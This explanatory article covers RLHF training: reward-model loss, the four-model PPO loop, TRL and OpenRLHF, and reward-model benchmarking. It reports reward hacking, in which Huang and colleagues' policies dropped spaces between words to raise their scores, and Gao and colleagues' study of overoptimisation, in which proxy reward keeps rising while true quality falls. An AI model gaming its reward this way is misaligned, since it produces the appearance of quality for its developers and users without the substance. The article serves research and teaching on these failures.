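# Open-source RLHF frameworks and reward-model benchmarks: TRL, OpenRLHF, RewardBench and how reward models are compared

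## Reward models and the four-model PPO loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can recognise one, such as summarising a long post. Developers first collect comparisons between answers and fit a *reward model* to them. This is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the *policy*, so that its responses score higher.

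TRL, a library from Hugging Face, and OpenRLHF, a later open-source project, provide code for RLHF training. RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, and later benchmarks compare reward models, mostly by counting how often each model gives the best response in a set the highest score. Doing well on these benchmarks does not guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy, largely because of how reward models learn to score responses and how the training loop uses those scores.

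### From comparisons to scores

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. The fine-tuned model then generates several responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Each judgment yields a *preference pair*, which consists of the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons instead of grades in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* because they found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. They had labellers choose the best of four responses, so that each reading of a prompt covered more responses. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022),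 OpenAI's researchers had labellers rank four to nine responses. Ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch element.

A reward model is a language model in which the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) is replaced by one that outputs a single number. The response's score is the output at the end-of-sequence token, the special token that closes a response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, also reports the outputs at other positions. For one summary, these included −4.87, −7.04 and −1.83, before a final score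 of 0.65. Training doesn't directly adjust the earlier outputs, so they can't be used to judge the response.

A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

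Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the preference probability is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With the scores the other way round, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give 0.5 and 0.69. A pair already in the right order by a wide margin therefore contributes almost nothing to training, while a confident mistake costs roughly as much as the size of its margin.

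The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability (0.82) and loss (0.20) as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every preference probability unchanged. That quantity may be +10 for one prompt and −3 for the next, so a score of 4 on a request for a poem and a score of 1 on a request for a proof do not show that the poem was better. The network's shared weights will impose some order across prompts, but the loss doesn't determine it. The loss does respond to the scale of the scores. Doubling the original scores to 4.0 and 1.0 raises the probability to 0.95.

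Developers set the free offset by hand. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, and Huang and colleagues did the same with their reference summaries. This sets one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the offsets between individual prompts undetermined.

### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classical RLHF. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Using PPO to train a language model with a learned reward requires four networks.

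| Model | Job in the loop | Usual starting point | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates responses | Supervised fine-tuned model | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | The same fine-tuned model | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | Fine-tuned model, then trained on preference pairs | No |
| Value model (critic) | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | Reward model | Yes |

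Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the TRL documentation page for PPO, lists a separate argument for each of the four models. If the user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses a copy of the policy.

At the start of each step, the policy takes a batch of prompts and samples a response to each, one token at a time. These responses are called *rollouts*. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 and let each response run to 53 tokens. The software stores the probability the policy assigned to each sampled token, because the update at the end of the step uses it.

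The reward model then scores each finished response. It was trained to score only at the end-of-sequence token, so its score for a response without that token isn't meaningful. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1, following what they understood to be OpenAI's procedure. This works as a penalty only if ordinary responses score above −1, so the scale's arbitrary zero point matters here.

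Next comes the *KL penalty*, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The reference model runs over the same tokens and returns the probability it would have given each one. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the penalised reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

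The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The log ratio in the formula, averaged over responses the policy samples, equals that divergence. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

In practice, the software splits the penalty across the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the last one, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) did in its experiments. In an invented example, a four-token response scores 2.0, β is 0.05, and the log ratios are 0.8, −0.2, 1.1 and 0.3. The log ratios sum to 2.0, so the penalty is 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10 and the penalised reward is 1.90. The per-token rewards are −0.040, +0.010, −0.055 and 1.985. The second is positive because the policy gave that token a lower probability than the reference model did.

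The deduction is only 0.10 over four tokens, but it can grow large over a whole summary. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 means deductions of 2.5 and 4.25 points. Both runs ended with a higher penalised reward than the others because their scores rose by more than the penalty. The policy had started running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the results to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time. This is reward hacking, because the policy raised its reward without the improvement in quality that the reward was meant to measure.

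OpenAI's researchers gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on. They also trained policies under penalties of different strengths and had labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but past a certain point labellers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

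Practitioners choose β by trial and error. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* settled on 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. The lower penalty helped training with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones, which would fit the idea that a better reward model stays reliable further from the starting policy. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target. The *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documentation page for verl, another open framework, describes the option of moving the penalty from the reward to the policy's loss.

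Judging whether a total of 1.90 is good *for this prompt* requires a comparison, which the value model supplies. At every token it predicts the remaining reward, and training reinforces what turned out better than predicted. The value model also has to correct for the arbitrary per-prompt offsets in the scores. If every response to some prompt scores about 10, a value model that has learned to predict 10 for that prompt cancels the offset.

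The difference between outcome and prediction is the *advantage*. Write $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ and $V(s_t)$ for the value model's prediction just before that token. Schulman and colleagues compute

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The first quantity measures how much the outlook improved with one token. The second adds up the later improvements with shrinking weights. The discount γ is normally 1 for language models, so that a reward at the end counts in full, and Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95. Continuing the four-token example with invented value predictions:

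| Token | Log ratio | Reward | Value prediction | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.040 | 1.2 | 0.260 | 0.640 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.010 | 1.5 | −0.090 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.055 | 1.4 | 0.245 | 0.516 |
| 4 (end) | 0.3 | 1.985 | 1.7 | 0.285 | 0.285 |

Every token has a positive advantage because the response did better than the value model initially predicted (1.90 against 1.2). This includes the second token, even though the prediction dipped after it. If λ were 1, the first token's advantage would be 1.90 − 1.2 = 0.70. Lowering λ makes the advantages depend more on the value model's predictions and less on the one sampled response, which reduces noise but makes them more sensitive to errors in those predictions.

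The last part of the step is the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the policy generated it. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

usually with ε = 0.2. Take the first token, with its advantage of 0.64. Raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3 the unclipped term is 0.83 and the clipped one 0.77; the minimum picks the second, which no longer changes with the ratio, so the incentive to go further vanishes. For a token with an advantage of −0.5 and the same ratio of 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped −0.65 over −0.60, and the pressure to bring the probability back down stays. The clip removes the reward for overshooting and leaves the correction of mistakes in place.

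On the first pass over a batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can take effect on later passes, since PPO reuses each batch, four times in Huang and colleagues' setup. Huang and colleagues also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it moves the ratios away from 1 before the policy has changed.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much the clip helps by comparing variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and at best 0.74 with a penalty for diverging from the previous policy. None of the tasks involved language, but the objective carried over to language models unchanged. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026),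 which proposes removing the clip, starts from the same formula.

The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but the clip acts on its distance from the policy at the start of the current step, while the KL penalty acts on its distance from the reference model, which stays fixed. Huang and colleagues' runs used a million responses in batches of 512, or nearly 2,000 steps. Over that many steps, a policy that changes only modestly at each one can still end up very far from where it began.

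A separate update on the same batch reduces the squared error between the value model's predictions and a target. That target is commonly the advantage plus the old prediction, which gives 0.64 + 1.2 = 1.84 for the first token above. In the summarisation work, OpenAI's researchers kept the value model's weights separate from the policy's because early updates to a shared network could damage the policy. They initialised the value model from the reward model, which already produces a number from a prompt and a response.

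After both updates, the policy generates again and the loop repeats. Hugging Face calls the penalised reward the ultimate objective of the training and tells users it should keep rising if all is well. This is a fair check for bugs, but Huang and colleagues' two runs with the missing spaces would have passed it.

### What four models cost in memory

Training a parameter takes far more memory than storing it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gave the accounting that most people still use. It assumes mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer. Mixed-precision training does most arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter for accuracy, and Adam tracks two running averages per parameter. Each trained parameter then needs 16 bytes, with 2 for its 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each of the two averages. *Placement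 Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts the same convention. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its 16-bit value.

For four models of 7 billion parameters each:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| **Total** | | **252 GB** |

The sum assumes that all four models are the same size, that PPO updates every parameter of the policy and the value model, that those two share no weights, that one copy of each model exists somewhere in GPU memory, and that a gigabyte is a billion bytes. It leaves out temporary buffers, memory lost to fragmentation, the working memory of text generation, and activations, which are the intermediate results a network must hold to compute gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues put activations at about 60 GB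 for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, with sequences of about a thousand tokens in batches of 32. This falls to about 8 GB if the software discards most of the activations and recomputes them when needed.

Even three GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, a common size in data centres, therefore fall just short of holding this setup. For their runs with 6.9-billion-parameter models, Huang and colleagues moved the frozen reference and reward models to CPU memory, which would free only 28 GB of the 252 in the table. The value model takes 44% of the total, which later methods such as GRPO save by not using one. OpenRLHF set out to spread the rest over many GPUs.

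Making the four models the same size is also a convention. InstructGPT used 6-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable.

### Ranking accuracy and best-of-N sampling

The usual way to judge a reward model without running PPO with it is to measure its *ranking accuracy*, the share of test items on which it scores the chosen response above every rejected one. Random guessing gets 50% when each item has one rejected response and 25% when it has three, as in most of *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

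People often disagree about which response is better, so the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to reach on human labels is well below 100%. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project 73%. Compared with those rates, the average accuracies of Huang and colleagues' reward models on the summarisation data look respectable: 62.8% at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Across batches of labelled data, however, the smallest model's accuracy ranged from 50.8%, close to chance, to 77.1%.

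*Best-of-N sampling* uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy draws N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no value model or gradients, but the policy must generate N times as many responses. A larger N selects harder on the score, so the method is also a low-compute way to test how well a score tracks quality under stronger optimisation. In the summarisation work, OpenAI's researchers used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting on ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting on any of the reward models.

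Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two reward models score the same four preference pairs. Model A scores the chosen response 1.5 points above the rejected one in three pairs and 0.1 below it in the fourth. Model B scores the chosen response 0.1 above the rejected one in the first three pairs and 6 below it in the fourth. Both models have 75% accuracy, but their average Bradley-Terry losses are about 0.34 and 1.98, and they would give a policy in training very different signals. Under model B, the policy would gain 6 points by producing the rejected response in the fourth pair, sixty times what it would gain by producing the chosen response in any other pair.

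Best-of-N sampling shares this indifference to gaps. Apply any increasing function to all the scores, and the same response comes out on top. PPO is different, as a result that Rafailov and colleagues use in their derivation makes clear. The policy that maximises the penalised reward exactly is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect here, just as it had none in the loss. A reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of one against the other by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a gap of 1.5 by about ten trillion. Real runs stop well short of that optimum, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show the direction in which training pushes the policy. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore define very different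 target policies if their gaps differ in size.

Huang and colleagues plotted their reward models' accuracy against the gap between the two responses' scores. The models were right more often when the gap was wide, but not at the rates the Bradley-Terry formula implies. When GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs, it agreed with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model 72.6% of the time and with the 1-billion-parameter one only about 40% of the time, though the two models' accuracy differed by just four points. The two runs whose outputs lost their spaces both used the 1-billion size. The policies in those runs were also smaller, so the reward model may not be the only cause.

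## 2019 to 2023: the first open code and what TRL provides

OpenAI published the first open code for training language models with RLHF in 2019, together with Ziegler and colleagues' paper. The repository contained scripts for fitting a reward model to human labels and for running PPO against it. OpenAI also released the labels, so outsiders could repeat the experiments without hiring labellers. Going beyond those experiments was harder because the code included no tool for collecting new labels, had been tested only on the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), and used TensorFlow, which most language-model researchers later gave up for PyTorch. The code OpenAI released a year later for its summarisation work could run the finished models but not train new ones.

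Even so, the code was sometimes a better record of the method than the papers. Huang and colleagues noticed that the summarisation paper misprints the spread of the starting weights in the reward model's output layer as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the network. The code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is about 45 times larger at a width of 2,048. Hugging Face still lists both OpenAI repositories as references for TRL's PPO trainer.

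Leandro von Werra started TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) in early 2020. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) dates the first commit to before the end of March 2020. TRL reimplemented PPO in PyTorch on top of Transformers, Hugging Face's library of pretrained models, so a user could load a model by name and start training it. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the documentation page for version 0.1.1, the PPO code largely follows the structure that Ziegler and colleagues introduced.

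Two more libraries, RL4LMs and trlX, appeared in 2022. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, accompanied *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022). Researchers could use it to swap in different reinforcement learning algorithms, tasks or automatic reward functions and compare the results. It worked with both translation-style encoder-decoder models and GPT-style models. trlX came from CarperAI, a group that grew out of the open-source collective EleutherAI. It began as a fork of TRL and added the distributed training needed for policies with tens of billions of parameters, as well as ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), which learns from a fixed set of scored responses instead of generating new ones. Neither library is among the nine that Hugging Face compared in March 2026.

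### Training a reward model in TRL

TRL's RewardTrainer needs a dataset with a chosen and a rejected response in each row. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the trainer's documentation page, the prompt can be in its own column or at the start of both responses. The text can be plain or a list of chat messages, in which case the trainer adds markup showing where each speaker's turn begins. The same page for the earlier version 0.8.6 required at least four columns, because users had to convert both responses into tokens themselves.

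The format cannot record ties, and Hugging Face's example of converting a set of human votes drops them. The trainer also discards any pair in which either text is longer than 1,024 tokens, unless the user raises the limit. A developer whose prompts include long documents could lose much of the data this way without noticing.

If the trainer is given the name of an ordinary language model, it loads the model with a new output layer, the scoring head, which has a single output. The head starts with random weights. LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices instead, so people who use it have to list the head explicitly among the parts to train, or the head will stay random.

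The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, which doesn't change when both scores in a pair shift by the same amount. TRL offers an optional extra term, from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), to pin them down:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) + \eta\,(r_c + r_r)^2.$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Hugging Face recommends an η of 0.01 but leaves the term off by default. Three pairs with scores of (12.0, 10.5), (2.0, 0.5) and (0.75, −0.75) each have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.20. With the extra term at η = 0.01, the losses become 5.26, 0.26 and 0.20. Training therefore pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero, which limits how far apart the scores for different prompts can get. The scores still aren't comparable across prompts, because the midpoint for a hard prompt ends up near zero even if every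 response to it is bad.

Version 0.8.6 also accepted a margin for each pair, a method Meta had used for Llama 2. Developers can use the margin to record how strongly labellers preferred one response, which the pair alone doesn't show. The trainer subtracts the margin from the score difference before computing the loss, so pairs with a stronger preference need a wider gap between scores. For a score difference of 1.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.47.

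During training, TRL logs the minimum, mean and maximum scores, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, and the ranking accuracy. It runs no evaluation by default, so this accuracy is measured on the training pairs. Users who want a held-out figure have to supply a second dataset and switch evaluation on. A held-out figure helps detect overfitting, which is a risk because TRL defaults to three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, whereas Huang and colleagues made one pass at 0.000003.

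### The PPO trainer, then and now

For years, TRL's users wrote the PPO loop themselves. In the documentation for version 0.11.0, from 2024, the user's code generates a batch of responses with the policy, computes a score for each one, and passes the prompts, responses and scores to a function called `step`, which applies the KL penalty and updates the weights. The score could come from anything that returned a single number, such as a rule about length or a word-overlap metric. Hugging Face's own example used a small classifier trained on film reviews.

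This version replaced the separate value model with a value head, a second output on the policy that predicted the remaining reward from the same internal representation the policy used to choose the next token. For the 7-billion-parameter models in the earlier memory table, this saves nearly all of the value model's 112 GB. But the value head started from random weights by default, which added to the risk that had led OpenAI to use separate networks.

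The current trainer, in TRL's experimental package, runs the whole loop itself once the user supplies a dataset and the models.

| | Version 0.1.1 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the loop | The user | TRL |
| Value model | A head on the policy | A separate network |
| KL coefficient | Starts at 0.2, then adjusts to hold the divergence near 6 | Fixed at 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000003 |
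| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Epochs per batch | 4 | 4 |

The separate value model uses more memory, but the user can initialize it from the reward model, as Huang and colleagues did. They cite earlier work in which this improved the policy's first updates and reduced its drift.

The new trainer works with fewer reward models than the old example did. The old example turned each response back into text before scoring it, so the reward model could have its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The new trainer passes the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, so both have to use the same tokenizer. As a result, a team may not be able to use the most accurate reward model it can find.

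The fixed KL coefficient also removes a safeguard. In the two runs where Huang and colleagues' policies stopped putting spaces between words, a controller with a KL target of 6 would have started raising the penalty early on. The current trainer also lacks two options from version 0.11.0, which skipped small batches in which the policy's probabilities had changed more than tenfold and could end an update early if the policy moved too far.

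Most of its defaults come from Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, including the sampling temperature of 0.7 and the response length of 53 tokens, which is the length of the longest reference summary in their data. Anyone who trains a chat assistant without changing the response length will cut answers off after two or three sentences.

The value coefficient of 0.1 matters less now that a separate network predicts value. When one network both generated text and predicted value, the coefficient controlled how strongly the value loss affected the shared weights. Now it scales only the value network's loss, and Adam largely cancels that scaling because it adjusts for the size of each parameter's gradients. The value loss has its own clip range, also 0.2. Once a prediction has moved 0.2 from its value at the start of the batch, moving further towards the target no longer lowers the loss.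 This limit is in units of reward, so a value model will take longer to learn to predict rewards if the reward model's scores are widely spread.

Users can also choose how TRL estimates the KL penalty. The default is each token's plain log ratio, $\ell$, and the alternative is $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$. The alternative has the same average and is never negative, and Hugging Face notes that it varies less. The two can give quite different totals for a single response. For the four-token example from the previous section, the alternative gives 0.74 and the plain log ratio gives 2.0.

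By default, TRL does nothing about responses that never reach an end-of-sequence token. Hugging Face recommends turning on a penalty, which the trainer subtracts from the score. If the reward model gives an unfinished response 6.0, Huang and colleagues' method would replace that score with −1, while a TRL penalty of 1 would lower it to 5.0, which may still be higher than the scores of most finished responses. Subtraction works wherever the reward model's zero lies, but only if the penalty is large compared with the spread of the scores. The user also has to set the trainer to treat the end token as a stop signal, an option that is also off by default.

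TRL logs more than a dozen metrics during PPO. Hugging Face advises watching the penalised reward and the average ratio between the new and old token probabilities, which should stay near 1. Values such as 2.0 or 0.1 mean that the updates are too drastic. TRL also reports two divergences: `objective/kl` compares the policy with the reference model, and `policy/approxkl_avg` compares it with the policy from just before the update. In the two runs with the missing spaces, the divergence from the reference model was the metric that signalled a problem. Reading a few responses would have confirmed it, and TRL prints samples ten times per run by default.

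To check the trainer, Hugging Face ran PPO on a 1-billion-parameter model for a million summaries of Reddit posts, starting from Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned policy and reward model. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, up from 33.0% before PPO. Hugging Face doesn't say what the summaries were compared with, but Huang and colleagues compared theirs with human-written ones. The result is good evidence that the code works but weaker evidence that the recipe is reliable, since it comes from a single checkpoint at the size where two of Huang and colleagues' own runs had failed.

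### Small choices in the recipe

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, many of which they recovered from OpenAI's code. Several concern the end-of-sequence token. Developers often reuse it as padding, the filler that brings all the texts in a batch to the same length. Training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end tokens, and the fine-tuned model often doesn't learn to stop. PPO then starts from a policy whose responses the reward model can't properly score. When Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, their trained models always learned to end their summaries. TRL's reward trainer still uses the end token as padding when a tokenizer has no padding token, but the problem Huang and colleagues describe arises earlier, in supervised fine-tuning.

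The prompt's format matters for similar reasons. When a post is too long, their code removes the last paragraph instead of cutting in the middle of a sentence. It leaves no space after "TL;DR:", the cue for a summary, because the tokenizer treats a space as part of the word that follows, so a trailing space can lead to odd output. Other details made little difference. For example, padding on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

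Before each update, their code also *whitens* the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the four advantages in the earlier example (0.640, 0.400, 0.516 and 0.285) made up a whole batch, they would become 1.36, −0.46, 0.42 and −1.33. PPO would now make the second and fourth tokens less likely because their advantages were below the batch average, even though the response as a whole beat the value model's prediction. Whitening also removes most of the effect of the reward model's scale. If all its scores doubled, the updates would change mainly because the KL penalty would be smaller relative to the scores.

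Whitening the rewards themselves is optional, and it is the only PPO detail that Huang and colleagues tested by running PPO with and without it. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. Since the judge's preferences varied with length in these experiments, the lower preference rate doesn't prove that the shorter summaries were worse.

For most of the other details, the evidence is OpenAI's code and reasoning about what would go wrong without them. That reasoning is convincing for the end token, but it doesn't show which details matter most. The full recipe worked at larger sizes, where the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter one OpenAI had released. The judge preferred the best of them to human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. The two failed runs used the same recipe, so getting the details right is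 not enough by itself.

### Comparing reward models before a shared test

Before RewardBench, teams usually judged a reward model by its ranking accuracy on preference pairs held out from their own data. OpenAI reported 72.4% for InstructGPT's reward models on labellers who had contributed training data, and 69.6% on labellers who had not. Huang and colleagues' best figure was 68.9%. These figures can't be used to rank the reward models, because the prompts, the labellers and the difficulty of the pairs all differed.

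A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on how difficult the test pairs are. The summarisation data includes a confidence rating from 1 to 9 for each held-out pair. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model was right on 79.5% of the pairs rated 1, 58.9% of those rated 4, 58.1% of those rated 6 and 76.5% of those rated 9. They were puzzled by the high accuracy at the lowest rating. A 1 probably meant the labeller was sure the first summary was better, and a 9 that the second was. Their results include no pairs rated 5, which would fit a scale whose midpoint means no preference. On this reading, a team could change the same reward model's accuracy by about 20 points by choosing easier or harder test pairs.

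Held-out data can also differ from the training data in ways that make the test harder. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs from 47 different match-ups between summary-writing policies, while the held-out pairs came from 241. News articles, which were not in the reward models' training data, were a bigger change, but the largest model scored 68.6% on them, almost the same as on Reddit posts.

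Comparisons within one team's split are more informative. Huang and colleagues used theirs to test direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A policy trained this way can score responses, using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. With the same data in the same order, DPO's scores were less accurate than an ordinary reward model's at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. Huang and colleagues suspect that the task is harder for DPO because it must change the probabilities of many tokens to make a large difference in reward, while a reward model can do so through its output layer.

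None of these comparisons measures what happens when a policy is optimised hard against the reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, then used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised policies against the proxies and could check each policy's gold and proxy scores at every stage.

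They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence follows from N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. It is 0.64 for N = 4 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for PPO:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

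α and β are fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both gold-score curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the start, where it makes the slope infinite.

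The fitted numbers changed smoothly enough with the size of the proxy to predict the peak gold score for a given size. Larger proxies let the policy reach a higher gold score before the score declined. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at about the same divergence.

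PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N sampling for a similar improvement, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. In this setup, stopping early would have worked as well, though Gao and colleagues warned that the finding might depend on their training settings. The finding is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable.

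They also checked whether proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons held up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence that they did. This is encouraging for held-out testing, but the conditions were unusually favourable. All the proxies learned from one labeller, which was itself a reward model, and the researchers tested them on comparisons from the same source as their training data. Two teams with different labellers and prompts had no such shared basis for comparing their reward models.

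## 2023 to 2024: OpenRLHF and running four models across many GPUs

The most direct way to compare two reward models is to train a policy with each and judge the results, but in 2023 this was expensive for large models. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues estimated in *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) that existing RLHF software often achieved less than 5% of the hardware's potential performance. Even a 6.7-billion-parameter policy typically needed a multi-GPU setup that many data scientists could not afford.

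Several open frameworks tried to reduce the waste. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in 2023, and OpenRLHF, a community project without dedicated funding, appeared the same year. In 2024, NVIDIA published NeMo-Aligner, and researchers at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong published HybridFlow, the original design of verl. All four had to both generate responses and train on them, two tasks that use GPUs in very different ways.

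### Why generation takes so long

According to OpenRLHF's README, RLHF training spends 80% of its time generating responses. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives that figure for Llama 2 7B on A100 GPUs. The share varies with the models, the software and the length of the responses. NVIDIA's timings for NeMo-Aligner imply that generation took 67% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter policy and 85% for a 405-billion-parameter one, which wrote longer responses. A later version of the *OpenRLHF* paper (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share is often over 90% when responses run to thousands of tokens.

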